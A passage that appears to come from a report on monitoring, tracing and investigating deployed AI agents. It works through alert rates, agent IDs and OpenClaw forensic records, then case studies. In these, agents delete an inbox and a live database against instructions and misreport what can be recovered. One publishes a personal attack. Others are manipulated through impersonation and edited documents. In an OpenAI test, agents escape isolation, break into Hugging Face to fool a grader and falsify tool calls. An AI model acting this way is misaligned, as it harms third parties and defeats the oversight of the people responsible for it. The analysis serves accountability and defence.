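Suppose also that one action in 100,000 is harmful, and that the monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and 0.5% of harmless ones. These rates are invented, but the calculation works the same way for others:

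real alerts = 240,000 × 0.00001 × 0.9 ≈ 2.2 a day

false alerts ≈ 240,000 × 0.005 = 1,200 a day

Only about one alert in 560 is real. At three minutes per alert, reviewing them takes 60 hours a day, or eight people working full-time. Reviewers also have to stay attentive through hundreds of false alarms to recognise a real one.

Better detection would barely help. If the monitor flagged every harmful action, staff would get one more real alert about every four days and the same 1,200 false ones. The false-alarm rate matters much more because almost all actions are harmless. For half of the alerts to be real, the monitor would have to flag only about one in 111,000 harmless actions, compared with one in 200 now.

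A more practical solution is to filter actions by their possible consequences before a person reviews them. The scaffold can do this with ordinary code, which can distinguish a tool call that reads a calendar from one that sends a file to a new address. Suppose 2% of actions could do serious or irreversible harm, and this 2% includes 90% of the harmful actions. If staff receive alerts only about these actions, and the monitor is as accurate on them as on the rest, the numbers change as follows.

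| | All actions | Consequential actions only |
|---|---|---|
| Actions checked per day | 240,000 | 4,800 |
| False alerts per day | 1,200 | 24 |
| Real alerts per day | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 1 in 560 | 1 in 13 |
| Staff time per day, at 3 minutes each | 60 hours | 78 minutes |
| Harmful actions that staff never see | One every 4 days | One every 2 days |

The filter cuts the work by 98% but roughly doubles the number of harmful actions that nobody sees. That is worthwhile if the additional misses are minor, such as an unnecessary calendar entry, but not if the filter sorts actions wrongly.

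False alarms may also be more common among consequential actions, because a legitimate payment to a new supplier looks much like a fraudulent one. Even if the monitor flagged 5% of the harmless actions in this group, it would raise 240 false alerts a day, a fifth of the original number.

With 26 alerts a day, the company can also have the scaffold hold each flagged action until a person decides, which it couldn't do with 1,200. Staff can then prevent harm instead of finding out about it later.

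The list of consequential actions has to include changes to memory, checklists and scheduled jobs. A filter that checked only for immediate effects would let through a false note, which harms nobody until a later run acts on it.

The company should keep the other alerts, though random checks would find very little. Only about one in 5,400 is real, so someone who read 20 a day would find a real one roughly every nine months. Software can search them for patterns instead, such as one add-on that keeps appearing.

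Anthropic filtered on a far larger scale when it searched for more incidents like the ones in its security tests. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. One person working full time would have needed about 230 years to read those at three minutes each. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

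In an earlier search, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed the models could have reached the internet. That selection missed some transcripts from tests with internet access, including that of the fourth incident. Staff who read only what a filter passes to them can't notice what it left out, so someone has to check the filter separately.

The problem changes if a thousand small companies run one agent each. Without the consequence filter, Ines would get about 1.2 false alerts a day. In a year she would dismiss about 440 of them and could expect less than one real alert. In Anthropic's experiment on approvals, testers were much less likely to refuse a dangerous command after 50 or more other prompts. Ines would reach 50 alerts in about six weeks, although prompts spread over weeks may tire people less than prompts in one sitting. With the filter, she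 would get nine or ten alerts a year and could read each one carefully.

### Tracing an agent from outside

A monitor inside the importer or its provider doesn't help an outsider who doesn't know whom to contact. An email from the importer's address at least identifies the importer, but a comment on a website or a contribution to an open-source project may show only an account name.

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, propose agent identifiers, which indicate whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction and which one it is. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues develop the idea. They would give an ID to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, and let people dealing with that instance look up related information. They compare this to an aircraft's ID, which identifies a particular Boeing 747 and leads to information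 about others of the same type. An outsider could then find out whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning agent, and an investigator could find out whom to question. Chan, Kolt and colleagues think IDs are most justified for agents that can have a large effect, for example by moving money or contacting people.

For the email assistant, the ID could be a code at the bottom of each message. Anyone who looked it up would find the importer's name as the agent's operator, the scaffold version and a number to call. Ines's name could stay in the importer's records, much as vehicle registries restrict who can look up the owner of a number plate.

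Recipients need a way to verify that an ID is genuine. Deployers who intend harm are unlikely to provide one voluntarily, so IDs will help more with accidents than with crime. This could change if banks, mail services and websites restricted agents without IDs. Privacy is a harder problem. If an agent uses the same ID everywhere, the services it visits can combine their records to profile its user. Using a different ID for each service prevents this but makes it harder to notice that one agent is behind several incidents.

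NIST, the US government's standards institute, has started work on the related problem of how organisations should identify their agents and control what they may do. In January 2026 it asked the public for information about securing agent systems. A month later, in the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), it asked companies how agents differ from other software, what problems they create for identity and authorisation, and how existing standards might need to change. These questions were for a proposed project, and the paper set no requirements for deployers.

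Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that a proposed NIST project would examine how logs can connect an agent's action to the agent's identity, and then to the person who gave the agent permission. NIST prefers to adapt existing standards, such as OAuth, which lets a user give a program limited access to an account without handing over a password, and OpenID Connect, which lets a service confirm who has logged in.

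The importer already has the first part of this chain because the assistant uses its own mailbox and token. It would also need to record whose instruction or approval each email depended on. Even if the importer had the complete chain, a supplier still could not see it, so the IDs that Chan and colleagues propose are a useful addition to NIST's work. The supplier could use the ID to reach the importer, which could then check its logs to find out who had authorised the email.

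In the actual leak, though, an ID would have reached the competitor that received the email, not the supplier whose prices it contained. The supplier could have traced the agent only if the competitor had shown it the message.

### What each party should have to do

The scaffold developer is in the best position to make monitoring possible. It can write code once, for every deployer, that pauses consequential tool calls, marks runs that a timer started, and stores the log where the agent can't change it. Hu and colleagues argue that records should appear continuously during a run so that someone can intercept the agent before it does harm. Only the scaffold can provide such records for every tool call.

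Requiring the developer to watch the agents too would be unreasonable. The volunteers behind an open-source scaffold have no access to the computers it runs on, and giving them access would create a new privacy risk. The developer's duty should therefore cover what the software can do and how it behaves by default. A deployer who removes features that this duty covers has rewritten the scaffold and should take on the duty.

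There is a good case for requiring providers to monitor automatically, but only for severe harms that are recognisable from the text, such as breaking into someone's computer. Only the provider can compare many customers, and the 20% overhead suggests a large company can afford it. The provider should also have to tell the deployer what it found, since the deployer can revoke the agent's credentials and may know whether the action was legitimate.

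A broad duty to detect every kind of harm would be much harder to defend. The provider would have to examine the private correspondence of many companies and still couldn't tell which suppliers are allowed to see which prices. Its false alarms would also interrupt work at companies that had done nothing wrong. *Visibility into AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, treats privacy and the concentration of power as concerns for any such monitoring.

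A monitoring duty on providers would not cover agents whose model weights run on the deployer's own machine, and a strict duty might encourage some deployers to run models that way. This is a reason not to depend on providers alone, but a weak reason to exempt them, because many deployers will continue to use hosted models.

If providers do have such a duty, outsiders need to check how well they carry it out. Jurkovic and colleagues reached a less favourable view of Anthropic's monitoring because they could read details that the public could not. Publishing every weakness would help attackers, so giving independent evaluators access to the details is better than publishing them in full.

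The deployer should have to review the actions that the scaffold holds, because nobody else knows what the task was meant to achieve. Small companies may not have the staff to review 440 alerts a year, but nine or ten is a modest burden for a company that lets an agent write to strangers. A private person whose agent only sorts their own photographs needs far less monitoring, since a mistake harms nobody else.

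The deployer is also the only party in the example that knows both that a leak happened and whose prices were in the file, so it should have to tell the supplier. The competitor has no obvious reason to, and the supplier might otherwise find out only when it starts losing orders.

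## Reconstructing an incident and who could have prevented it

When the importer calls the supplier about the leaked prices, the supplier will ask how it happened and whether it could happen again. To find out, an investigator preserves the records, builds a timeline, finds what triggered the harmful turn, and works out what was in the context window at that moment. This reveals a series of causes, such as a default setting or the address an add-on used. For each cause, the investigator asks who chose it, who could see it, who could have stopped it, and what stopping it would have required.

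In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) worked out which records an OpenClaw agent leaves behind. They installed a version from early February 2026 on a virtual machine, carried out one action at a time, and compared copies of the disk from before and after each one. They also read the source code. OpenClaw has since moved some of this information into a database, so an investigator should check which version was running before looking for a particular file.

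### Preserving the records

Most of the records are in a hidden folder called `.openclaw`. The runtime logs are in `/tmp/openclaw/`.

| Record | Location | What it contains | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session transcripts | `agents/<id>/sessions/` | Messages, tool calls and results, some reasoning, changes of model, compaction | A deleted session disappears from the index, though its file remains under a new name |
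| Runtime logs | `/tmp/openclaw/` | Start and end of runs and tool calls, sometimes the tools on offer | OpenClaw deletes them after 24 hours |
| Settings and backups | `openclaw.json` and `.bak` files | Model, channels and permissions, now and earlier | The dates are approximate |
| Instructions and memory | `workspace/` | Personality, standing instructions, notes | Files contain only their current text |
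| Timed jobs | `cron/` | Each job's definition and run history | The work itself may be in a separate transcript |
| Delegated tasks | `subagents/runs.json` | Work the agent passed to helper agents | Entries may disappear within an hour |
| Full input to the model | Not stored | | The investigator has to reconstruct it |

The logs are the most urgent to preserve. Each time OpenClaw starts, it deletes log files older than 24 hours. If the leak happened on Friday night and the program has been running since, Friday's log may still exist on Monday morning, but restarting the program would delete it.

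Karin Moll, the importer's IT manager, should therefore begin by revoking the agent's token at the mail service, which changes nothing on the computer. She can then copy both folders, or take a snapshot of the whole virtual machine, before stopping the program. The `.openclaw` folder also contains access tokens and keys, so she has to protect the copy.

Nobody should question the agent before the copy exists. Each question adds text to the conversation and can trigger compaction or lead the agent to write new notes.

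Other companies hold some of the evidence. The mail service has a log of what the agent actually sent, and the model provider may have kept the requests it received. The importer should ask for both quickly, in case these companies also delete old records.

Some scaffolds leave much less evidence. Gruber and Hilgert compared their results with an earlier study of AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for running several agents together. That study recovered no structured record of tool calls. A deployer that chooses such a scaffold has to add its own logging before anything goes wrong.

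### Building the timeline and finding the trigger

Each tool call in an OpenClaw transcript has an ID, and its result has the same ID, a timestamp and a note of whether the call failed. The investigator can compare these entries with the mail service's log, which the agent cannot alter. If OpenClaw's own log contains a tool call that is missing from the transcript, someone may have tampered with the transcript.

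The timeline should also show what the user could see. The transcript contains tool calls, and sometimes reasoning, that never appeared in the chat window. Ines, the purchaser who made the request, may have seen only a message saying that the suppliers were up to date.

To find the trigger, the investigator works backwards from the harmful action to the last thing that came from outside the model, such as a message, a timer or the end of a background command. An entry labelled "user" was not necessarily written by a person, because heartbeat prompts and the tasks an agent gives to its helper agents also carry that label. The tool call that started a helper agent should be in the main agent's transcript.

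Gruber and Hilgert sort actions into four groups: those a user directly instructed, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those it initiated autonomously, and those whose origin is indeterminate. The price list belongs in the second group, since Ines had asked for suppliers to be kept up to date but had not mentioned prices. The last group is useful because it lets an investigator admit that the records don't show how an action originated.

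### Reconstructing the context window

OpenClaw does not store the complete text the model received at each call. This is the most serious gap in its records, because the model's output depends on that text.

The investigator has to reconstruct the incident from the transcript, the settings, and the instruction and memory files. If the agent changed one of these files with its tools, the transcript contains the change, and the investigator can often recover the earlier version. Changes a person made in a text editor do not appear in the transcript. OpenClaw sometimes keeps a list of the files it loaded, but the list may be missing or cover only the latest state.

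The transcript also marks each compaction, so the investigator can see where an earlier instruction may have dropped out of the model's input.

A scaffold could save every input. A heartbeat in the user's main conversation can involve about 100,000 tokens, or roughly 400 kilobytes of text. With 48 heartbeats a day and five model calls in each, the saved inputs would total about 96 megabytes a day, or 3 gigabytes a month. That much storage is cheap. The bigger drawback is that the importer would have to protect a second copy of everything the agent reads, including the suppliers' prices.

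An investigator can check a reconstruction by replaying the run on a copy of the agent, and can repeat the replay with another model. But a single replay proves little. Gruber and Hilgert found that even when they held fixed everything they could control, a request for a reminder could lead OpenClaw either to create a timed job or to edit the heartbeat checklist.

### Who could have stopped each link

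Suppose the timeline of the leak shows that a heartbeat started the run. The investigator might then fill in the chain like this.

| Link | Who chose it | Who could see it | Who could have stopped it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended request | Ines | Ines | Ines, by naming the suppliers and the subject | A minute |
| Run at night | Scaffold developer, by default | The importer, in the settings | The importer | Slower replies overnight |
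| Access to price lists | The importer | The importer | The importer | Staff attach price lists themselves |
| First of two matching addresses | Plugin author | Plugin author, from three bug reports | Plugin author, with a warning | A few lines of code |
| Sending without approval | Scaffold developer, by default | Scaffold developer and importer | Either of them | One approval per attachment |

The second and third questions have to stay separate because a party that could easily have stopped the leak, as Ines could, may have had no way to foresee it.

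The investigator should judge how hard each preventive measure would have been by what each party knew before the leak, and should also consider how many other accidents the measure would have prevented. A warning about double matches prevents one kind of mistake, but keeping the price lists away from the agent would have prevented this and any other leak of them through the agent, whatever the cause.

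### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

If the agent is later asked why it sent the file, its answer comes from a new call to the model and is only an interpretation of the text in the record. The answer will usually be fluent, but it may be a poor interpretation if compaction has since removed the relevant part.

The wording of the question also affects the model's answer. "Why did you ignore my instruction?" presupposes that the instruction was in the model's input. A model trained to be agreeable is likely to accept this and apologise, even if the scaffold had already dropped the instruction.

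Reasoning that the model wrote before it acted is better evidence, but incomplete. Gruber and Hilgert note that the providers of Claude and Gemini return summaries of the reasoning instead of the full text. They also cite two studies from 2025 in which the models' reasoning often omitted cues that had shaped their answers.

The agent's explanation can still provide a lead. If the agent writes that it took the address from a note, the investigator can look for the note. If nothing in the records could confirm or refute the explanation, the investigator should disregard it.

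### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected an OpenClaw agent to her main email inbox. Her instruction, which Willison (2026) quotes on his weblog, was to suggest what to archive or delete and do nothing until she told it to, but the agent started deleting emails.

Yue's screenshot shows part of the timeline. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one with the comment "Nuclear option". Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she stopped the agent by killing all the processes on the machine.

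TechBriefly (2026) reports more than 200 deleted emails, while Fortune (2026) reports that the agents deleted her entire inbox. The "nuclear" command in the screenshot covered only messages from before 15 February that were not on a "keep list", so "entire" is probably an exaggeration.

All the reports that compaction caused the deletions rely on Yue's account. She wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which made the agent lose her instruction. This fits how OpenClaw works and explains why the same set-up had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. But it is her inference, and she was not certain of it. When another user suggested that the agent might have had instructions to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find, but that she might have missed something and had not figured that part out. According to AIChief, TechCrunch could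 not independently verify what had happened.

The agent's transcript could show whether she was right. If the agent only made suggestions until a compaction and began deleting soon afterwards, compaction is the likely cause. An investigator could then replay the run many times from just after the compaction, restoring her instruction in half of the replays.

The lost instruction doesn't explain why the agent continued after 6:01, because by then Yue had sent new instructions. The model may not have received them. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw sessions can hold incoming messages in a queue. If Yue's messages were waiting there, the scaffold had failed to deliver them, and a more obedient model would have made no difference. The order of entries in the transcript would also help settle this.

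Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake", and she had the easiest way to prevent it. She wanted only suggestions, so she could have let the agent read her mail but not delete it. Her weeks of testing were sensible, but the test inbox was too small to fill the context window. A deployer can test for this failure with a large inbox of worthless mail.

OpenClaw's developers could also have prevented it. The version Gruber and Hilgert studied, from the same month, could hold high-risk tool calls until a person authorised them. A rule like this survives compaction because it is in the program, not the model's input. If it had covered bulk deletion by default, users would have had an occasional extra request to approve.

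After the deletions, the agent apologised and saved a rule in its memory that it must show a plan and get approval before acting, but this rule is only another written instruction.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Yue at least knew where the agent was running, but when an agent called MJ Rathbun attacked a stranger the same month, nobody could find its operator.

The stranger was Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The agent had submitted a small change to make the library faster. Shambaugh explains in his blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he rejected it because the project requires a person to be involved in new contributions. He had also set the task aside for beginners to practise on. Willison (2026) noted at the time that the agent responded on GitHub, where the project keeps its code, with a link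 to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. The post was about 1,100 words long.

Shambaugh did not have the agent's transcript, so he worked from its public GitHub activity. Using a method from a reader, Robert Lehmann, he found that the agent had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. It published the attack eight hours into this period.

No person keeps up such a pattern for 59 hours, so software was almost certainly running the account. But the attack took only an hour or two, and the operator could have ordered it with one message. In a March interview with Weiss for *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh accepted that someone could have been steering the agent for part of the time.

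The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. In the statement Shambaugh reproduces, the operator denied ordering the post or reading it before publication, and described the agent as a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software. The operator had told the agent to create timed reminders for almost everything and manage them itself. When it reported comments, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". When it reported complaints about the attack, the operator told it to act more professionally but left it running.

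The operator also released the agent's personality file, SOUL.md, which describes the agent as a "scientific programming God". It includes instructions not to stand down, to champion free speech and not to be an asshole, but no instruction to attack anyone. OpenClaw lets an agent edit this file, and the operator did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech had been added or changed.

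Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent. He has good evidence against a human impostor, since the posts were long, researched, and published faster than a person could write them. But an agent would write just as quickly if its operator had ordered the attack, so he has to rely largely on the word of an anonymous operator with a reason to play down their own part. The agent's later apology and the absence of further attacks give the operator's account a little support.

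The transcript on the operator's machine would be far better evidence. It should contain any message the operator sent in the hours before the attack. It would also show whether the agent added the combative lines to SOUL.md with its own tools. If a complete transcript contained no such edit, someone probably typed the lines in directly.

The agent's own account only adds confusion. In a later GitHub comment, it wrote that after the incident its operator had told it not to waste effort arguing with maintainers. In the same comment, it named itself as the operator that had deployed it and given this guidance.

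Who could have prevented the attack depends much less on who is telling the truth. If the operator ordered it, they could have chosen not to. If they did not, they had still given an agent a public blog, told it not to ask before responding, and did not read its posts. Checking posts about named people would have taken a few minutes a week, and the operator could also have removed the attack afterwards.

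The operator had run the agent on an isolated machine with its own accounts. This is good practice for protecting private data, but it hid the operator's identity because the accounts led to no known person. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Shambaugh told Weiss that tracing the operator would take a subpoena to GitHub, another to Google and perhaps more. Few people would seek subpoenas over a post that, in Shambaugh's view, was not libellous.

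GitHub could have made the operator easier to reach by requiring a verified contact for every agent account. MJ Rathbun's profile identified it as an agent, so the rule would have applied here, though other operators could avoid it by not declaring their agents. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the account, which was important because its public activity was the main evidence outside the operator's control.

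### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with the coding agent of Replit, an online programming platform. The blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes a Fast Company report that the app, its database and the agent were all on Replit. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the live database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. According to Tom's Hardware, the deletion erased records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

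The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data, but he found that it could, as his posts in LatestLY confirm. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. Anyone who believed the agent about its own platform would have given up on recoverable data.

When Lemkin asked why, the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", which no record could confirm. It also admitted violating explicit instructions, but only after he had complained, so the admission does not establish that the freeze instruction was in the model's input during the deletion. An investigator would have to check Replit's records.

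Even if the freeze was there, it was only text. Replit acknowledged in an announcement collected by PulseAugur that apps had until then used a single database for development and live customer data, so an agent that could change development data could also destroy customer data. Lemkin knew the old rule that nobody touches the production database, but on Replit he had no separate production database to protect.

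Replit chose this design, knew about it and could change it for every customer. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" (Fortune, 2025) and announced automatic separation of the two databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode for the agent. Replit began work on the separation that weekend, so the cost was probably not prohibitive. The separation took longer to reach every customer, and Replit's 2026 documentation still includes manual steps for some older apps.

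Lemkin could have kept a backup elsewhere or tested the rollback before he needed it. Both precautions take little effort, but each protects only one customer, and neither would have stopped the deletion.

Replit supplied both the scaffold and the hosting, so it was clear whom to contact. It could also compare the agent's actions with the database's history without asking another company. But Replit, which had the best records, was investigating its own product, and Lemkin had little besides his chat history to check its findings against.

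### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied failures in a setting where nobody was hiding who owned the agents. They set up six OpenClaw agents and invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine and had an email account, a connection to the chat service Discord and unrestricted use of the command line. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The owners took part in the study, and the team published the Discord logs.

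The aim was to find out what could go wrong, so the eleven main cases can't be used to estimate how often it does. The paper also covers five cases in which the attacks mostly failed. For example, one agent refused more than 14 variations of a request that used fake administrator commands.

Some of the failures began with how an agent judged a request. One agent refused to give a researcher a Social Security number from an email, but sent the complete email when asked for that instead. Another gave a stranger a list of 124 emails after he claimed to be in a hurry.

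Other failures depended on what an agent could check or remember. A researcher changed his Discord name to that of an agent's owner. In a channel where he had already spoken with the agent, it noticed the impersonation because his user ID had stayed the same. In a new private channel, it took him for its owner and deleted its own memory and settings files. The same agent saved a link to a "constitution" that another researcher could edit. He later added invented holidays with special rules to the document, and on one of them the agent tried to get other agents to shut down.

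In one case, an agent using Kimi K2.5 kept stopping with an "unknown error" when asked about politically sensitive subjects, such as the imprisonment of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. The team traced the errors to the model provider's service, which the agent's owner could not change.

The team also misjudged what was triggering two agents' messages. The agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took one down. The team then learned that a person had been prompting them every few messages. When the researchers later set up such a loop on purpose, the agents kept it going for at least nine days.

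Shapira and colleagues use the case of an agent called Ash to ask who is responsible. A researcher who was not Ash's owner emailed it a secret, then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email. When she kept pressing, it offered a "nuclear" solution, resetting its email account, and she approved this twice. The reset cut Ash off from its mail, and the owner had to reinstall the software. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the owner found it still in the mailbox on the mail provider's website. The paper later says that Ash deleted the owner's entire mail server, which is too strong, since it deleted only the local set-up.

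The paper lists five candidates for blame: the researcher, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers who gave the agent unrestricted command-line access, and the model provider. It leaves open which of them is responsible, and concludes that responsibility in such systems can be neither clearly attributed nor enforced under current designs.

It is more useful to ask who could have prevented each step. The owner knew that Ash had unrestricted command-line access and took orders from strangers, and could have limited either one. The team had allowed both for the experiment, but an ordinary deployer would not have that excuse. The researcher knew she was not the owner and could have withdrawn her request when Ash proposed the reset. OpenClaw's developers could have required the owner's confirmation before an agent destroyed anything at a stranger's request.

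Several people could easily have prevented the harm, and it is hard to divide the blame among them. Doing so would take a rule about what each party owes the others. More evidence would not help, because the team already had the logs and everyone's cooperation.

### Missed chances in the four cases

| Case | Party | Missed chance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue's inbox | Yue, as deployer | Give the agent access to read mail but not delete it | None while she wanted only suggestions |
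| Yue's inbox | OpenClaw's developers | Require approval for bulk deletion; let a stop message interrupt a run | Occasional approvals; development time |
| Yue's inbox | Model provider | Train the model to check before deleting in bulk | More questions during harmless tasks |
| Attack on Shambaugh | Operator | Read posts about named people before publication | A few minutes a week |
| Attack on Shambaugh | OpenClaw's developers | Have the program notify the operator when the agent edits its personality file | One message per edit |
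| Attack on Shambaugh | Model providers | Train models to refuse to write personal attacks | Some refusals of fair criticism |
| Attack on Shambaugh | GitHub | Require a verified contact for agent accounts | Extra work for harmless accounts |
| Replit's database | Replit, as scaffold developer and host | Separate live data from development data | Development work, which it began within days |
| Replit's database | Lemkin, as user | Keep a backup elsewhere, which would have limited the damage | Perhaps an hour |
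| Ash's email | Owner | Limit who can give the agent destructive commands | A less useful agent for other people |
| Ash's email | Researcher who made the request | Withdraw it when the agent proposed the reset | None |
| Ash's email | OpenClaw's developers | Require the owner's confirmation for a stranger's destructive request | Delays for people other than the owner |

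## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, where one company filled every role

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got past their isolation, reached the internet and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had trained the models, set up the software around them, chosen the test and started the runs. It was therefore the model provider, scaffold developer, deployer and user. Hugging Face had no part in the test.

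Other companies and researchers contributed a little. Outside researchers wrote the test, another company made the server software that failed to contain the agents, and Hugging Face's platform had flaws of its own. But OpenAI decided to run this test on that server with most of its safeguards off, so there is little doubt that it should answer for the result. The difficulty is that OpenAI has to explain what happened, but it also holds most of the records and decides who else may read them.

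### Who knew what, and when

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler considers "who knew, and when" the question most likely to matter after an incident like this. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report. The "board" is a message board that the agents improvised on a server they installed software from.

| Date | What happened | Who knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used the board, and some agents reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team | Incident leaders still did not understand the board's significance in July |
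| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents under test, which were using the board | On-call staff | Advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after agents overloaded the server | Incident leaders | Rebuilt the server, which erased the board; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which did not know whose agents they were | Locked them out |
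| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | The public | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19 July | An alert revealed agents attacking OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's security staff | Began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies compared stolen credentials and found a match | Both companies | OpenAI began containing the agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | The public | |

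Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI recognised the agents as its own, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

OpenAI detected the attack on Hugging Face indirectly. The alert on 19 July concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and staff investigating it found Hugging Face's credentials. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, the company might have taken longer to discover that it was the source. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

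Stopping the test on 27 June would probably not have been enough. OpenAI did pause its tests on 5 July, but staff fixed the weaknesses they had found and restarted the tests two days later. They treated the agents' activity as a security problem with one server, while the people who had seen agents exchanging messages in May had information pointing to a wider problem. In late August, OpenAI was still reviewing how its staff had handled these early signals.

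### Twelve hundred agents

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, visited OpenAI's offices to examine the agents' behaviour. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that it intended to keep separate. About 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

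In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) explained the attack as an attempt to obtain the test's solutions. The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string as proof. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents already had a way to generate these strings without exploiting anything. But the agents had read the paper describing the test, and concluded that an automated grader would check how they had obtained the strings. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, so that they could fool it.

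OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had generated. Hiding the solutions better would therefore not have removed the main reason for the attack, though telling the agents how OpenAI would grade them might only have led them to cheat sooner.

Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack on purpose. At about 1:30 a.m. UTC on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the runs but could not identify it. Other agents continued until Hugging Face locked them out the next day.

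### What the investigators could not examine

OpenAI limited the inquiry to 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence dates from 7 July or later. The limits excluded the first message boards, the attack on OpenAI's own systems, the safeguards, and OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies. So the inquiry can't explain why the warnings in May and June failed.

The researchers spent six days on site over three visits, though OpenAI had planned for only two days. OpenAI at first supplied about 285 transcripts and later increased the total to about 1,300. The extra time mattered because, until the third visit, the researchers thought "PHASEONE" was a phase in one of the agents' projects, when it was actually the name of an agent that had coordinated hundreds of others.

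The researchers could not read all the transcripts in six days because most were extremely long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors, expect they missed others, and could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had falsified while practising how to deceive the grader. All the falsifications the researchers found were small and obvious, but subtler ones would have been harder to find.

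The counts are more reliable than the explanations of why agents acted. To check how complete their data was, the researchers traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the agents that wrote them. They estimate that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. The explanations required much more interpretation, often by GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues state that the report discloses anything else OpenAI removed that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. In a footnote, they acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in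 drafting, though they stand by their conclusions.

### Sorting the causes

**Model.** OpenAI had trained the internal model for persistence and for collaboration with other agents. Its training had also rewarded cheating. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing it, but it broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings in forbidden ways increasingly often during one of the training runs behind this model. This training gave the model habits that made an escape during the test more likely.

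**Scaffold and infrastructure.** The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to one shared server, which did not keep its users' activity separate. OpenAI also gave some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its customers get, and agents with larger budgets were more likely to join the message board. A smaller budget would have ended many runs before the agents ran out of permitted approaches and turned to unpermitted ones.

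After the incident, OpenAI ran a model on ExploitGym in ChatGPT's scaffold, with ChatGPT's standing instructions, and found that the rate at which it attacked infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This effect is far larger than any scaffold effect in Huyut's simulated bank, but OpenAI gives only the ratio, not the underlying rates. If the number of attackers had also fallen a hundredfold, 7 agents would still have taken part. That might have been enough for the incident to happen, since a single agent started the main message board and another found the first working credentials for Hugging Face.

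As the deployer, OpenAI switched off safeguards to measure what its models could do without them. Filters that block hacking would have lowered the scores, so OpenAI had a good reason to remove them. But the measurement was a poor reason to leave out its existing monitors, which can watch a run without changing the result.

OpenAI also gave the agents tasks that may have been impossible to complete legitimately. The 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. ExploitGym had estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be exploited in the required way, and the instructions ruled out every other way.

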